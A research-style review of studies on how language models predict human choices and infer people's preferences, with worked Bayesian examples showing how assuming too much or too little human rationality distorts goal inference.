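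### Learning from experience

People often have to learn the odds from experience. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, when a history of payoffs replaced stated odds, the leading conversational models' choices became much less like a payoff maximizer's and more like people's. The leading reasoning models' choices changed moderately or hardly at all, while people came closer to maximizing the payoff. The gap between a model's behaviour and people's can therefore shrink or grow depending on how the same gamble is presented, partly because people's choices change too.

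Results differed on a task with repeated feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players repeatedly draw cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks give larger immediate payoffs but lose money in the long run. All five models beat the 120 human players, and all but GPT-4o came close to two standard strategies for learning under uncertainty. Two of those four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are not reasoning models, so near-optimal play did not depend on reasoning training. Perhaps repeated feedback lets a model correct itself in a way that a list of past payoffs does not.

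The models' results were closer to optimal than their methods were. By the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, which had the same long-run return, while each model favoured one of them. Four of the five models also reacted more strongly to losses than people did, although strong loss aversion is usually considered a human bias.

In the betting task, players guessed which of two colours of box hid a coin and decided how much to stake. The models picked the more common colour almost every time, but people often didn't when the split was six boxes to four. People staked around a quarter of their points at six to four and much more at nine to one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90% at any odds and earned the most, because staking that much brings the highest average return whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. Gemini usually staked less than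 30% and earned less than people. The results show that a model's overall score can be near the optimum while its individual decisions match neither textbook theory nor human behaviour. Since these were all the models' own choices, they don't show that DeepSeek-R1 would expect a person to stake 90%.

### Do more capable models assume more rationality?

Larger models often score as more rational themselves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, using a benchmark that covers reasoning, biases, economic choices and games. The benchmark also includes questionnaires on which a model can raise its score by reporting that it enjoys thinking, so the overall score is weak evidence of how rationally a model makes any particular kind of decision.

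Among the open models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, larger ones generally resembled both the payoff-maximizing chooser and people more closely than smaller ones did. This can happen just because small models answer more erratically, which lowers their correlation with both. A rising correlation with expected value is therefore weak evidence of growing over-rationality. Cases where people's choices differ from expected value are a better test, such as the 26% of choices13k problems on which most people preferred the gamble with the lower expected value.

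There is less direct evidence about how models picture people. On gambles with stated numbers, the stronger models of early 2024 predicted more rational choices when they reasoned in writing. In the repeated games, Shapira and colleagues found that tuning harmed predictions more in larger models. In bargaining, for example, the base models' median lead in correlation over tuned models rose from 0.22 below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 14 billion and above. The researchers did not show that tuning made the larger models expect more rational behaviour. On the stories about mouldy chips, GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview, so the error does not simply depend on a model's age.

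The claim that more capable models assume people are more rational is thus reasonably well supported when a model reasons in writing about a choice with explicit payoffs and probabilities. It does not hold in general. When models answered preference questions immediately, the larger models of 2023 and 2024 were more human-like, and even reasoning models made odd choices about prices, delays and unknown odds. For the models of 2025 and 2026, the results on gambles cover the models' own choices, not their predictions of what people would choose. GPT-5.1 took the option with the higher expected payoff almost every time, but the experimenters did not ask it to predict how many of their 360 participants would do the same.

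## Inferring preferences from observed choices

An assistant often has to infer what people like from what they chose. Liu and colleagues tested language models on this with an experiment that psychologists had already run on people. They concluded that the models, like people, interpret choices by assuming that others are rational. The best model's answers did closely match people's, but the task doesn't provide enough evidence about assumed rationality to support this conclusion.

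### Ranking 47 choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed a choice that somebody had supposedly made among one to five bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a particular candy, X, and the students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of the students instead got cards showing choices among sets of electric shocks, and judged how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X.

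If there is only one bag, or if every bag contains X, the choice gives no evidence of a preference for X. Taking X and three other candies over a single candy is weak evidence, since nearly anyone would prefer four pieces to one. Taking X alone over a bag of four other kinds is strong evidence, and on average the students ranked that card highest.

Jern and colleagues explained the rankings with a Boltzmann forward model and Bayes' rule. In their model, a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its contents, and β is 1.

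### Two choices worked by hand

Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with equal probability, and the person takes X over A. If X is worth 2, the person makes this choice 73% of the time when A is worth 1 and 50% when A is worth 2, or 62% on average. If X is worth 1, the average is 38%. The observer's belief that X is worth 2 therefore rises from 50% to 62%.

Now suppose the person chooses X over a bag containing both A and B. That bag is worth 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Someone to whom X is worth 2 would choose X 28.9% of the time, and someone to whom X is worth 1 would choose it 13.9% of the time. The probability that X is worth 2 rises to 28.9 / (28.9 + 13.9), or 68%, so this choice is the stronger evidence that X is worth 2.

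With shocks, the order reverses, and taking X over A is stronger evidence that X is mild than taking X over A and B together. Suppose each shock has a utility of −1 (mild) or −2 (severe). Taking X over A still raises the belief that X is mild to 62%, but taking X over both raises it only to 55%, because almost anyone would take one shock rather than two. The students' rankings reversed in the same way. On a scale where 47 is the strongest evidence, the average rank with candies rose from 30.5 for X over A to 37.8 for X over both, while with shocks it fell from 29.9 to 24.2.

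### Absolute and relative utility

An observer needs a rule to turn updated beliefs into a ranking. Jern and colleagues' absolute-utility model ranks the choices by the average utility of X after the update, E(u_X | choice). Their relative-utility model ranks them by the probability that X has the highest utility of all the items, P(u_X is highest | choice).

The two rules rank choices in almost the same order for candies, where each has a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, but they can disagree for shocks. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together rather than shock B alone probably finds both A and X mild, so absolute utility ranks this choice high. But the choice does not show whether X is milder than A. Choosing X when A, B and X are offered separately does show this, so relative utility ranks that choice higher.

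The students' average ranking matched relative utility on this pair, and relative utility also fitted the shock rankings slightly better overall (0.93, against 0.90 for absolute utility). But of the 39 students in the shock condition, a group of 13 followed relative utility closely and a group of 10 followed absolute utility. Neither rule fitted another six well, and the remaining ten did not fall into any sizeable group.

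### How the language models ranked the choices

GPT-4-Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues showed the models two choices at a time, covering all 1,081 possible pairs, and asked which one more strongly suggested a liking for X. They then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. They did this 43 times with candies and 42 times with shocks, or five times for Claude 3 Opus, whose answers cost more. They also shuffled the colours, the bags and the order of the choices, so the models probably could not simply recall the published ranking.

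These are the correlations when the models reasoned in writing first:

| Who ranked the choices | Candies, with people | Candies, with absolute utility | Shocks, with people | Shocks, with absolute utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
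| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| People | – | 0.98 | – | 0.90 |

GPT-4o came closer to the students' average ranking than a typical student did. Individual students' rankings correlated with that average at a mean of 0.90 for candies and 0.76 for shocks. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o because each of its ranks combines many separate judgments, so random errors partly cancel out.

The zero-shot correlations were much weaker. GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks, and its correlation with absolute utility fell to 0.59 and 0.24. Llama-3-8B's correlations with people were 0.28 and 0.17.

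With candies, the zero-shot rankings of four of the five models correlated more strongly with how improbable the choice was, ignoring the person's preferences, than with people's rankings. For GPT-4o, the correlation with improbability was 0.77. Improbability is a poor guide to preference when, for example, four bags all contain X. The person had only a one in four chance of taking that particular bag, but would have got X from any of them, so the choice doesn't show that they like X. The zero-shot models seem to have been worse at inferring preferences, which is different from assuming that people are less rational.

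### The argument from the rankings

Liu and colleagues' argument can be set out in three steps:

1. People interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational.
2. Language models rank the choices almost as people do.
3. The models therefore share people's expectations of one another, and these expectations are more rational than people's actual behaviour.

The models' overly rational predictions about gambles give the conclusion some independent support. The agreement between models and people is also well established, at least for the stronger models on the candy task. The argument is weaker on whether a ranking can reveal how rational an observer thinks people are, and on how much people idealize each other.

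### What a ranking leaves out

The people on the cards were imaginary, so they had no true preferences against which to check either ranking. A high correlation shows only that the two rankings agree. A stricter test uses a user with a real or simulated preference that the model must discover to make good recommendations. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models without special training often fail at such tasks.

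A ranking also shows which choice is stronger evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. The table repeats the calculation for three values of β and gives the observer's belief, starting from 50%, that X has the higher of its two possible utilities.

| Observed choice | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy X over A | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| Candy X over A and B together | 58% | 68% | 92% |
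| Shock X over A | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| Shock X over A and B together | 54% | 55% | 54% |

After seeing someone take candy X over A and B together, an observer who assumes β = 0.5 leans slightly towards thinking that X is worth 2, while one who assumes β = 3 is nearly sure of it. Yet all three observers would put the two candy choices in the same order and reverse that order for shocks. *Bayesian Fine-tuning* makes the related point that, when making recommendations, many different beliefs can lead to the same best action, so correct behaviour does not show which beliefs produced it.

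The full experiment has the same limitation. Jern and colleagues found that a model in which people always choose the highest-utility option would have ranked the 47 choices almost the same way as their noisy model.

Liu and colleagues also call the noisy version rational in this experiment. Its published figures imply that the imaginary person, when offered two single candies, takes the one they like less about 22% of the time. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.95 with this model therefore cannot show that it expects people to make fewer mistakes than they do. In the gambling experiments, by contrast, the rational benchmark always chose the option with the higher expected value.

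Rankings depend slightly on β. For example, a person might take X over a single bag containing both A and B, or over A and B in separate bags. In the example with utilities of 1 and 2, the combined bag gives much stronger evidence at β = 3 (92% against 83%), but the separate bags give very slightly stronger evidence at β = 0.1. The students ranked these two choices almost level on average, at 37.8 and 37.7. One could perhaps estimate an observer's β from pairs like this, but not from a correlation across all 47 choices, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking barely changes the correlation.

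The correlations do allow a rougher check on whether GPT-4o idealized people more than the students did. If its ranking of the shock choices had differed from the students' only at random, its correlation with absolute utility would have been about 0.87 × 0.90, or 0.78. The reported figure was 0.68, so where GPT-4o disagreed with the students about shocks, it tended to depart from the rational model. For candies, the same calculation gives 0.95, which matches the reported figure. Neither result suggests that GPT-4o assumed more rationality than the students did.

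For shocks, an observer may not need a model of how people choose. Jern and colleagues tried to predict the students' average ranking from simple features of each card, such as the number of items in the chosen set. Two fitted features were enough to outperform the absolute-utility model for shocks, but ten were not enough for candies. A language model could therefore reach a fairly high correlation on shocks just by counting items.

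### How rational do people expect others to be?

Liu and colleagues write that, according to Jern and colleagues, people ascribe "almost perfectly rational" decision-making to others. An experiment in the original study is evidence against this. Thirty people compared eight pairs of choices that would provide equal evidence of a preference if the chooser were perfectly rational. In two of the pairs, the only difference was how many times the person had made the same choice. A perfectly rational chooser with a preference makes the same choice every time, so repetition adds no evidence. Repetition does add evidence if the chooser is noisy. With β = 1 and the utilities used above, seeing X chosen over A a second time raises the belief that X is worth 2 from 62% to 71%. In all eight pairs, the choice that participants on average judged to be stronger evidence was also the stronger evidence under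 the noisy model. Liu and colleagues did not give these pairs to the language models, although the pairs would have tested the assumption of rationality more directly than the 47 choices did.

Other experiments do suggest that people idealize each other to some extent. In *Predicting Behavior from the World*, Johnson and Rips (2014) told participants about Angie, who wanted her shrub's flowers to turn red and could choose among three fertilizers, which had a 70%, 50% and 10% chance of working. Even when Angie did not know these chances, participants thought she was more likely to choose the best fertilizer than the middle one, though the effect was much smaller than when she did know. Johnson and Rips think that people sometimes predict behaviour from the facts of the situation rather than from the other person's beliefs. This resembles the language models' mistake about Mary, whom they expected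 to react to mould she could not see.

*You must know something I don't* (2019) reports that adults who saw someone fail to maximize utility inferred that the person had private information justifying the choice. Faro and Rottenstreich's participants also idealized others when predicting their risky choices.

Evidence also suggests that people predict others' choices by drawing on their own habits, which are not especially rational. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in iScience*, describes a study in which researchers experimentally shifted participants' appetite for risk. Computational modelling suggested that participants used the same mechanisms to predict other people's choices as to make their own, except when the other person had a very strong attitude to risk. If so, people's own biases should carry over into their predictions.

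These studies support a weaker premise than the one Liu and colleagues use. People often expect others to choose better or know more than they actually do, but they also allow for error. A language model that shared these expectations would still overestimate human rationality in some situations, though the experiment with candies and shocks does not show by how much.

### Matching expectations or matching behaviour

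Liu and colleagues distinguish between training a model to match how people behave and training it to match how people expect others to behave. This distinction is useful regardless of the ranking results. They suggest training separate models for the two purposes. A simulated participant should keep human habits such as accepting a worse result to save effort, while a model that matches expectations should drop them. They also guess, without testing it, that imitating text written by people pushes a model towards human behaviour, and that learning from raters' preferences pushes it towards human expectations.

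Matching expectations helps when people choose their actions in order to be understood. Someone who knows that an assistant is watching may take X over a fuller bag to show how much they like X. The assistant will learn this only if it interprets the choice as the person intended. Matching expectations also helps when the assistant is acting. Ho and Griffiths point out that engineers can use models of how people interpret behaviour to anticipate how people will read a machine's actions.

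It is hard to tell when someone's choice is meant as a signal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement but is unsure about the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person just walking somewhere uses it half the time, whereas a person teaching the robot always does. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees someone take the pavement. If it treats the person as an ordinary walker, its belief that the grass is allowed falls to 33%. If it treats them as a teacher, that belief falls to zero. The second conclusion is correct if the person is teaching, but far too strong if they just happened to take the pavement.

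Milli and Dragan proved that, under fairly general assumptions, treating a non-teacher as a teacher is never better than treating a teacher as a non-teacher. They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some participants knew that a learner would study their route. Even for these people, an observer that assumed ordinary goal-seeking identified the dangerous tiles at least as accurately as one that assumed teaching. One reason may be that people who are trying to teach don't do so consistently. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the goal-seeking model did.

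Human expectations are a poor guide to a person's preferences when that person chose by mistake. If someone takes the wrong bag because they misread the label, other people may well infer that they like what they took. A model that shares those expectations will agree with the observers and still be wrong about what the person wanted. Human raters could miss this error, or even reward it, because the inference looks reasonable to them. To detect it, researchers need an independent record of the person's preferences.

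A model that predicts behaviour better does not necessarily give better inferences either. In the grid experiment, the teaching model predicted the would-be teachers' routes better than the ordinary model did, but it was no better for identifying the dangerous tiles. Milli and Dragan also constructed a small example in which a forward model with exactly the right action frequencies infers goals less accurately than one with the wrong frequencies. This is because the observer wrongly assumes that two goals are equally common, when one is twice as common as the other, and the wrong frequencies happen to cancel that error.

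## What an over-rational model of people does to goal inference

If a language model assumes people are more rational than they are, its inferences about their goals can go wrong in two ways. If it doesn't account for random mistakes, it becomes too confident, though further observation usually corrects the error. It can also miss a systematic bias and infer a goal the person doesn't have, in which case further observation only makes it more confident in the wrong goal. Simple arithmetic is enough to demonstrate both effects, but there is much less evidence from experiments on language models themselves.

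### A language model as the likelihood

The system that Zhang and colleagues built for people searching a simulated flat shows where a language model fits into Bayes' rule. Its test has 600 questions about 134 videos, each containing about 36 actions. To find out what somebody wants, the system compares two hypotheses, each combining a goal with a belief about where things are. It works in five steps:

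1. It turns the video and the accompanying text into a written description of the rooms, containers, objects and actions.
2. It tracks where the person might believe each object to be, starting with every possible place and updating as the person looks around.
3. For each action, it reads off the probability that the language model gives to that action under each hypothesis.
4. It divides one probability by the other and adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all the actions.
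5. It chooses the hypothesis with the higher total.

Leaving out a term for the person's latest belief, the sum is

log [P(g₁ | actions) / P(g₂ | actions)] = Σ log [π(a | g₁, b₁) / π(a | g₂, b₂)]

where π is the language model's probability for an action a, given a goal g and a belief b. With invented numbers, suppose James walks to a cabinet. The model gives this a probability of 60% if he wants wine and thinks it is in there, and 20% if he wants a pear from somewhere else. The odds that he wants wine triple. A model that expects people to take the direct route more reliably might give 90% and 5%, and the same few steps across the room would multiply the odds by 18.

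The assumption that people are rational comes from π rather than from the equation itself, and in this system part of it comes from training. Zhang and colleagues first trained a small model on actions from 1,000 computer-generated videos, then trained it to prefer "effective" actions (concise and successful outputs) to "ineffective" ones (long descriptions or failed actions). This training probably lowered the likelihood the model assigns to a real person's failed attempts. The system applies this effect to a much larger model by multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after training to those before. If training doubles the small model's probability for a good action and halves it for a bad one, the large model's odds of the good action over the bad one quadruple.

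The training raised the largest model's accuracy on this test from 69.4% to 81.3%, compared with 93.0% for people. But a program generated the behaviour in the videos, so expecting few mistakes may have been correct. The score also depends only on which hypothesis a system ranked first, so 51% confidence and 99.9% confidence would get the same mark.

Other systems state the assumption openly. *AutoToM* (2025), which automates the choice of a model for each situation, describes Bayesian inverse planning as assuming the agent acts rationally according to that model. This still allows for false beliefs, since a person can act sensibly on a mistaken one. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* compares language models with an "optimal" observer of someone walking to a restaurant. The observer assumes the person starts out 95% sure that each restaurant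 is open and has a 1% chance of making a random move. Apart from the person's doubt about whether restaurants are open, it therefore treats a wrong turn as about a hundred times less likely than the right one. A language model that allowed for more human error would be further from this standard.

### Too little error

Suppose a person has one of two goals, A or B, and each goal favours a different action by one unit of utility. The person's true β is 1, so they take the action their goal favours 73% of the time. The observer initially considers A and B equally likely and assumes that β is 3.

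Each action for A multiplies the odds of A by exp(β), and each action for B divides them by the same amount, so only the lead matters:

| Lead for one goal | Belief in that goal at β = 1 | Belief at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 action | 73% | 95% |
| 3 actions | 95% | 99.99% |
| 5 actions | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

After three actions for A and two for B, this observer is 95% sure of A, when it should be 73% sure. In about 12% of five-action sequences, most of the actions point to the wrong goal, and the observer is at least 95% sure of that goal. Its confidence averages 98%, but it is right only 88% of the time. An observer with the correct β is right equally often, but its confidence averages 88%.

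Both observers always make the same best guess here, so they get the same accuracy score. Their confidence differs, which matters when a decision depends on it. Suppose an assistant steps in once it is 95% sure. With an assumed β of 3, it steps in after the first action and is wrong 27% of the time. With the correct β, it waits until one goal leads by three actions, which takes about six actions on average, and is wrong 5% of the time.

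An over-rational model can also change which goal the observer thinks is most likely, if the observer starts out favoring one. Suppose it is 90% confident that the goal is B. One action for A should raise its belief in A from 10% to 23%. If the observer assumes β = 3, that belief rises to 69%, so one slip by the person is enough to overturn a well-founded belief in B.

The chance that most actions point to the wrong goal falls from 12% after five actions to 2.7% after 15 and 0.7% after 25, so an observer with the wrong β still eventually infers the right goal. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but someone who has misread a label may take the wrong action 25 times in a row.

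*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves in general that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, the probability that someone with goal A takes the action for B is 27% at β = 1, 4.7% at β = 3 and 0.7% at β = 5. In the paper's simulations of people giving very noisy feedback about routes through a grid, assuming β = 1 led to much worse inferences than fitting β to the simulated person. Setting β too low did less damage than setting it too high, so the researchers recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate.

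People may already make some allowance of this kind. In a treasure-hunt game in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players could accept a small penalty to watch where a better-informed player was heading. They tended to watch slightly longer than a model that weighed the penalty against the benefit of watching. The researchers suggest that people wanted to see an extra step or two in case the other player's last move was a mistake, but they did not test this explanation.

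### When assuming too little rationality costs more

The advice to err on the low side rests partly on the paper's argument that, for people who never make mistakes, the true goal is always among the best-fitting explanations, whatever β the observer assumes. This is true in the example with goals A and B, because both goals give the same advantage, but it is not true in general. The proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and when that sum is included, goals that make the observed choice an easy one fit better.

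Suppose a careful shopper values one tea at 10 cents more than another and buys it 20 times out of 20. An observer who assumes β = 1 per dollar would expect this record about once in 400,000 tries if the difference in value were 10 cents, but 38% of the time if it were $3. The observer will conclude that the shopper strongly prefers this tea, and an assistant that relied on this conclusion might pay $2 extra for it. An observer who assumes β = 30 per dollar would expect the same record 38% of the time if the difference were 10 cents and nearly always if it were $3, so it would keep both possibilities open. Assuming too little rationality is the expensive mistake here, because it leads the observer to mistake the shopper's consistency for a strong preference.

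Assuming too low a β also delays the inference. Suppose someone with a true β of 3 is heading for a fire extinguisher. An observer who knew this β would be 95% sure of the goal after one step. An observer who assumed β = 0.3 would need to see ten more steps toward the extinguisher than away from it to be as sure, which takes about 11 steps on average. These are calculations, not experimental results, but they show that a low β is safest when acting wrongly does more harm than waiting and the strength of the preference doesn't matter.

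### A bias left out

Now suppose that the sure $4 always comes from a firm called Blue and the even chance of $10 from a firm called Red. People take the $4 seven times in ten because they are drawn to certainty. They do not care about the firms at all. The observer assumes that people maximize expected value with some Boltzmann noise, but allows that they might like one of the brands. If b is the value in dollars of a liking for Blue, the observer's model fits the choices when

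β × (4 + b − 5) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847

which gives b = 1 + 0.847/β. The imaginary liking is worth $2.69 at β = 0.5, $1.85 at β = 1 and $1.28 at β = 3. However high β is, it never drops below $1, the amount of expected value that people seem to give up.

More data does not help. If the share of people who take the $4 stays at 70% and the observer assumes β = 1, its approximate 95% range for b develops like this:

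| Choices observed | Range for the liking | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.49 to $3.20 | $0 |
| 100 | $1.42 to $2.28 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $1.71 to $1.98 | $0 |

The observer could not detect its error from these choices, because its model predicts the 70% exactly. The error does harm when the observer applies the inferred liking for Blue to other choices. If people were offered a sure $4 from Blue or a sure $5 from Red, they would take the $5. An assistant that assumed they liked Blue would value Blue's offer at $5.85 and choose it for them, losing them a dollar.

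The observer's best-fitting model would match the data perfectly until the firms swapped products. The observer would then expect about 95% of people to take the gamble from Blue, but only 30% would. An assistant may never collect this evidence, because if it thinks its user likes Blue, it may stop showing anything from Red. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a theory from economics to analyse such loops in general. A learner with a misspecified model settles on whichever version of it best fits the data that the learner's own actions produce, and those beliefs can then justify repeating the same actions.

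Evans and colleagues constructed a case in which allowing for a bias reverses the inference. A simulated person goes out to eat three times, twice to a doughnut shop and once to a vegetarian café. On one of the doughnut trips, the person seems to be walking to the café but gives in to temptation when passing the doughnut shop. On the café trip, they take a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that includes impatience assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. Without impatience, the model infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show which answer people favour, but it shows that many of them did not simply count the visits.

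### Separating a preference from a bias

Swapping the labels would rule out a liking for Blue, but the observer could then decide that people like certainty. Some people may indeed value knowing what they will get, and an assistant should respect that. Others may make the same choices because of a mistake that they would want to correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The person who takes the $4 may want money and be drawn to certainty. They may also be perfectly rational and want exactly what they did, or hate money and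 always fail to avoid it. Watching them in more situations does not show which is true, even if the observer learns what they would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd explanations are no more complicated than the sensible ones, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Describing a person as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what they do takes hardly any more code than describing the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of human biases takes a lot. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so an explanation that gives the person the opposite of their true preferences is about as simple as one that gives them the true ones. This part of the argument is only semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design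 a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

To choose between explanations, an observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Inferring people's goals is still possible, but every observer relies on such assumptions, and one with an over-rational model of people counts most biases as preferences.

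### How much harm a wrong model does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm by simulating people with known goals and known biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Treating a biased person as noisily rational led to such poor inferences that keeping the original beliefs could be better than learning from the behaviour. The same happens in the brand example if the observer starts undecided between no liking for Blue and a liking worth $1.85. After ten choices, seven of them for the $4, the observer gives the false liking a probability of 98%, so its original beliefs were more accurate.

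This seems to contradict the finding that a noisy model with a fitted β handles many biases well. The results probably differ partly because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10. In the brand example, an observer that fitted β to similar choices with no brands involved would get β = 0, so it would learn nothing about brands from the brand choices and stay at 50%. A fitted β can therefore prevent false conclusions, but it does so by discarding what the choices might have revealed.

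Assuming that people are too rational can make goal inference much worse, because biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour does. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. An observer with the correct model of this driver gave the true preferences a probability of about 25%, almost no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by going off the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. The observer then gave the true preferences a typical probability of about 50%. Noise can also be informative. If someone always takes the better option, their choices show only which option is better, but how often a noisy person makes mistakes also shows how much better it is.

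Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred goals better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of people can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong inference about their goals. The proof covers actions that can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, the true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model, with the observed actions as the most likely ones, while the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact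 actions the observer happened to see, and real biases are unlikely to line up with the observed actions in this way.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a constant c as the goal varies. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as the goal changes must not become attractive again. Under this condition,

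expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error of the forward model

where the error of the forward model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

The guarantee still allows a large error in the inferred liking for Blue. With β = 1 and no liking for either brand, the observer's model predicts that 27% of people will take the $4, but 70% do. The KL divergence is about 0.40 and c is about 0.20 over the relevant range, so the theorem allows the inferred liking to be wrong by up to about $2.02. The actual error is $1.85. Under this condition, a small error in the forward model does limited harm, but leaving out the certainty effect is a large one.

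Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and had an observer use the program's flights to infer where the landing pad was. The observer's estimates steadily improved as its model of the pilot changed from a nearly perfect one to the imitation of the players. In a separate simulation with pilots who were still learning the game, the inferred goal was again more accurate when the pilots' behaviour was closer to the assumed model. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such learners mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring a learner's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

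A simple model can also be the safer choice when people differ from one another. In Milli and Dragan's grid data, not everyone who was asked to teach behaved like a teacher. When they simulated such a mixed population, the observer that assumed everyone was teaching dropped to 90% accuracy, while the one that assumed ordinary goal-seeking was hardly affected. A mixed model predicted the real participants' actions much better, but giving it to the teaching observer did not improve its inferences about them.

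A model that predicts people's actions better can still be worse at inferring their goals. In a constructed example with nine observed actions, the better predictor gives those actions four times the probability that the other model does. Yet it gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the other model. Correcting a language model's predictions of people should usually improve its inferences, but researchers need to check the inferences separately.

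### Evidence from language models

Most of these theoretical studies use simulated people, and the observers are algorithms with an explicit formula for human choice. For language models, the best evidence concerns predictions. GPT-4o, for example, predicted the higher-value gamble in 97% of problems, while most people chose it in only 74%. The β of 3 in the first example is illustrative, not an estimate for any language model.

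Researchers could test for overconfidence directly by showing a language model choices, some of them mistaken, made by people with known goals, and asking it how probable each goal is. They could then check how often the model is right when it gives a goal a 95% probability. To test for a missing bias, they could use choices that have an ordinary explanation other than the preference in question.

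Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, came close to the second kind of test. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchanged one for one. In one condition, they also told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choices, so these reports don't show that people liked Tenits more. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure amount in a single currency. They still favoured sure amounts in the currency people had supposedly preferred.

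If this reflects an inference about people, an observer who expected perfect rationality would not make it. Such an observer would see that people had taken the larger sum because it was larger, and would conclude nothing about Tenits. The models seem not to have considered what someone without the preference would have done, which is the comparison that Bayes' rule requires. A language model can therefore infer a preference that does not exist without overestimating anyone's rationality.

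The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of goal inference. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured the models' own later choices and did not ask the models what people preferred, so the models may have copied the reported choices without inferring anything. The prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently" just before listing the choices, which gave the models a reason to think a preference existed.

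In another experiment, the models read research papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices. An assistant that did this for a user would be treating a known bias as a guide to what the user wants. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which for a choice between gambles was mainly about how people behave, so copying the bias may have been the models' best way to follow the instruction.

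## Ways to correct the model of people

A developer whose language model overestimates how rationally people act can train it on real human choices, make its predictions less certain, use a separate model of human limits to score the actions, or change the prompt. Some of these methods only add the noise missing from the model's predictions, while others can also add a missing bias, such as people's preference for a sure $4.

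### Training on human choices

The most direct remedy is to train the model on people's choices. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, gave Meta's LLaMA descriptions of the choices13k gambles. They left the network unchanged and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the numbers in its last layer. On problems left out of the fitting, the regression's error was about 3% lower than that of the psychological model BEAST.

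However, the original LLaMA chose worse than people, so the fitting did not correct over-rationality. People's average payoff per choice was 1.24 below that of always taking the best option, compared with 1.85 below for the original LLaMA and 1.35 below for the fitted version. Training on human choices should also help a model that starts out too rational, since it moves predictions towards the frequencies of human choices whichever direction the error is in, but this experiment did not test that.

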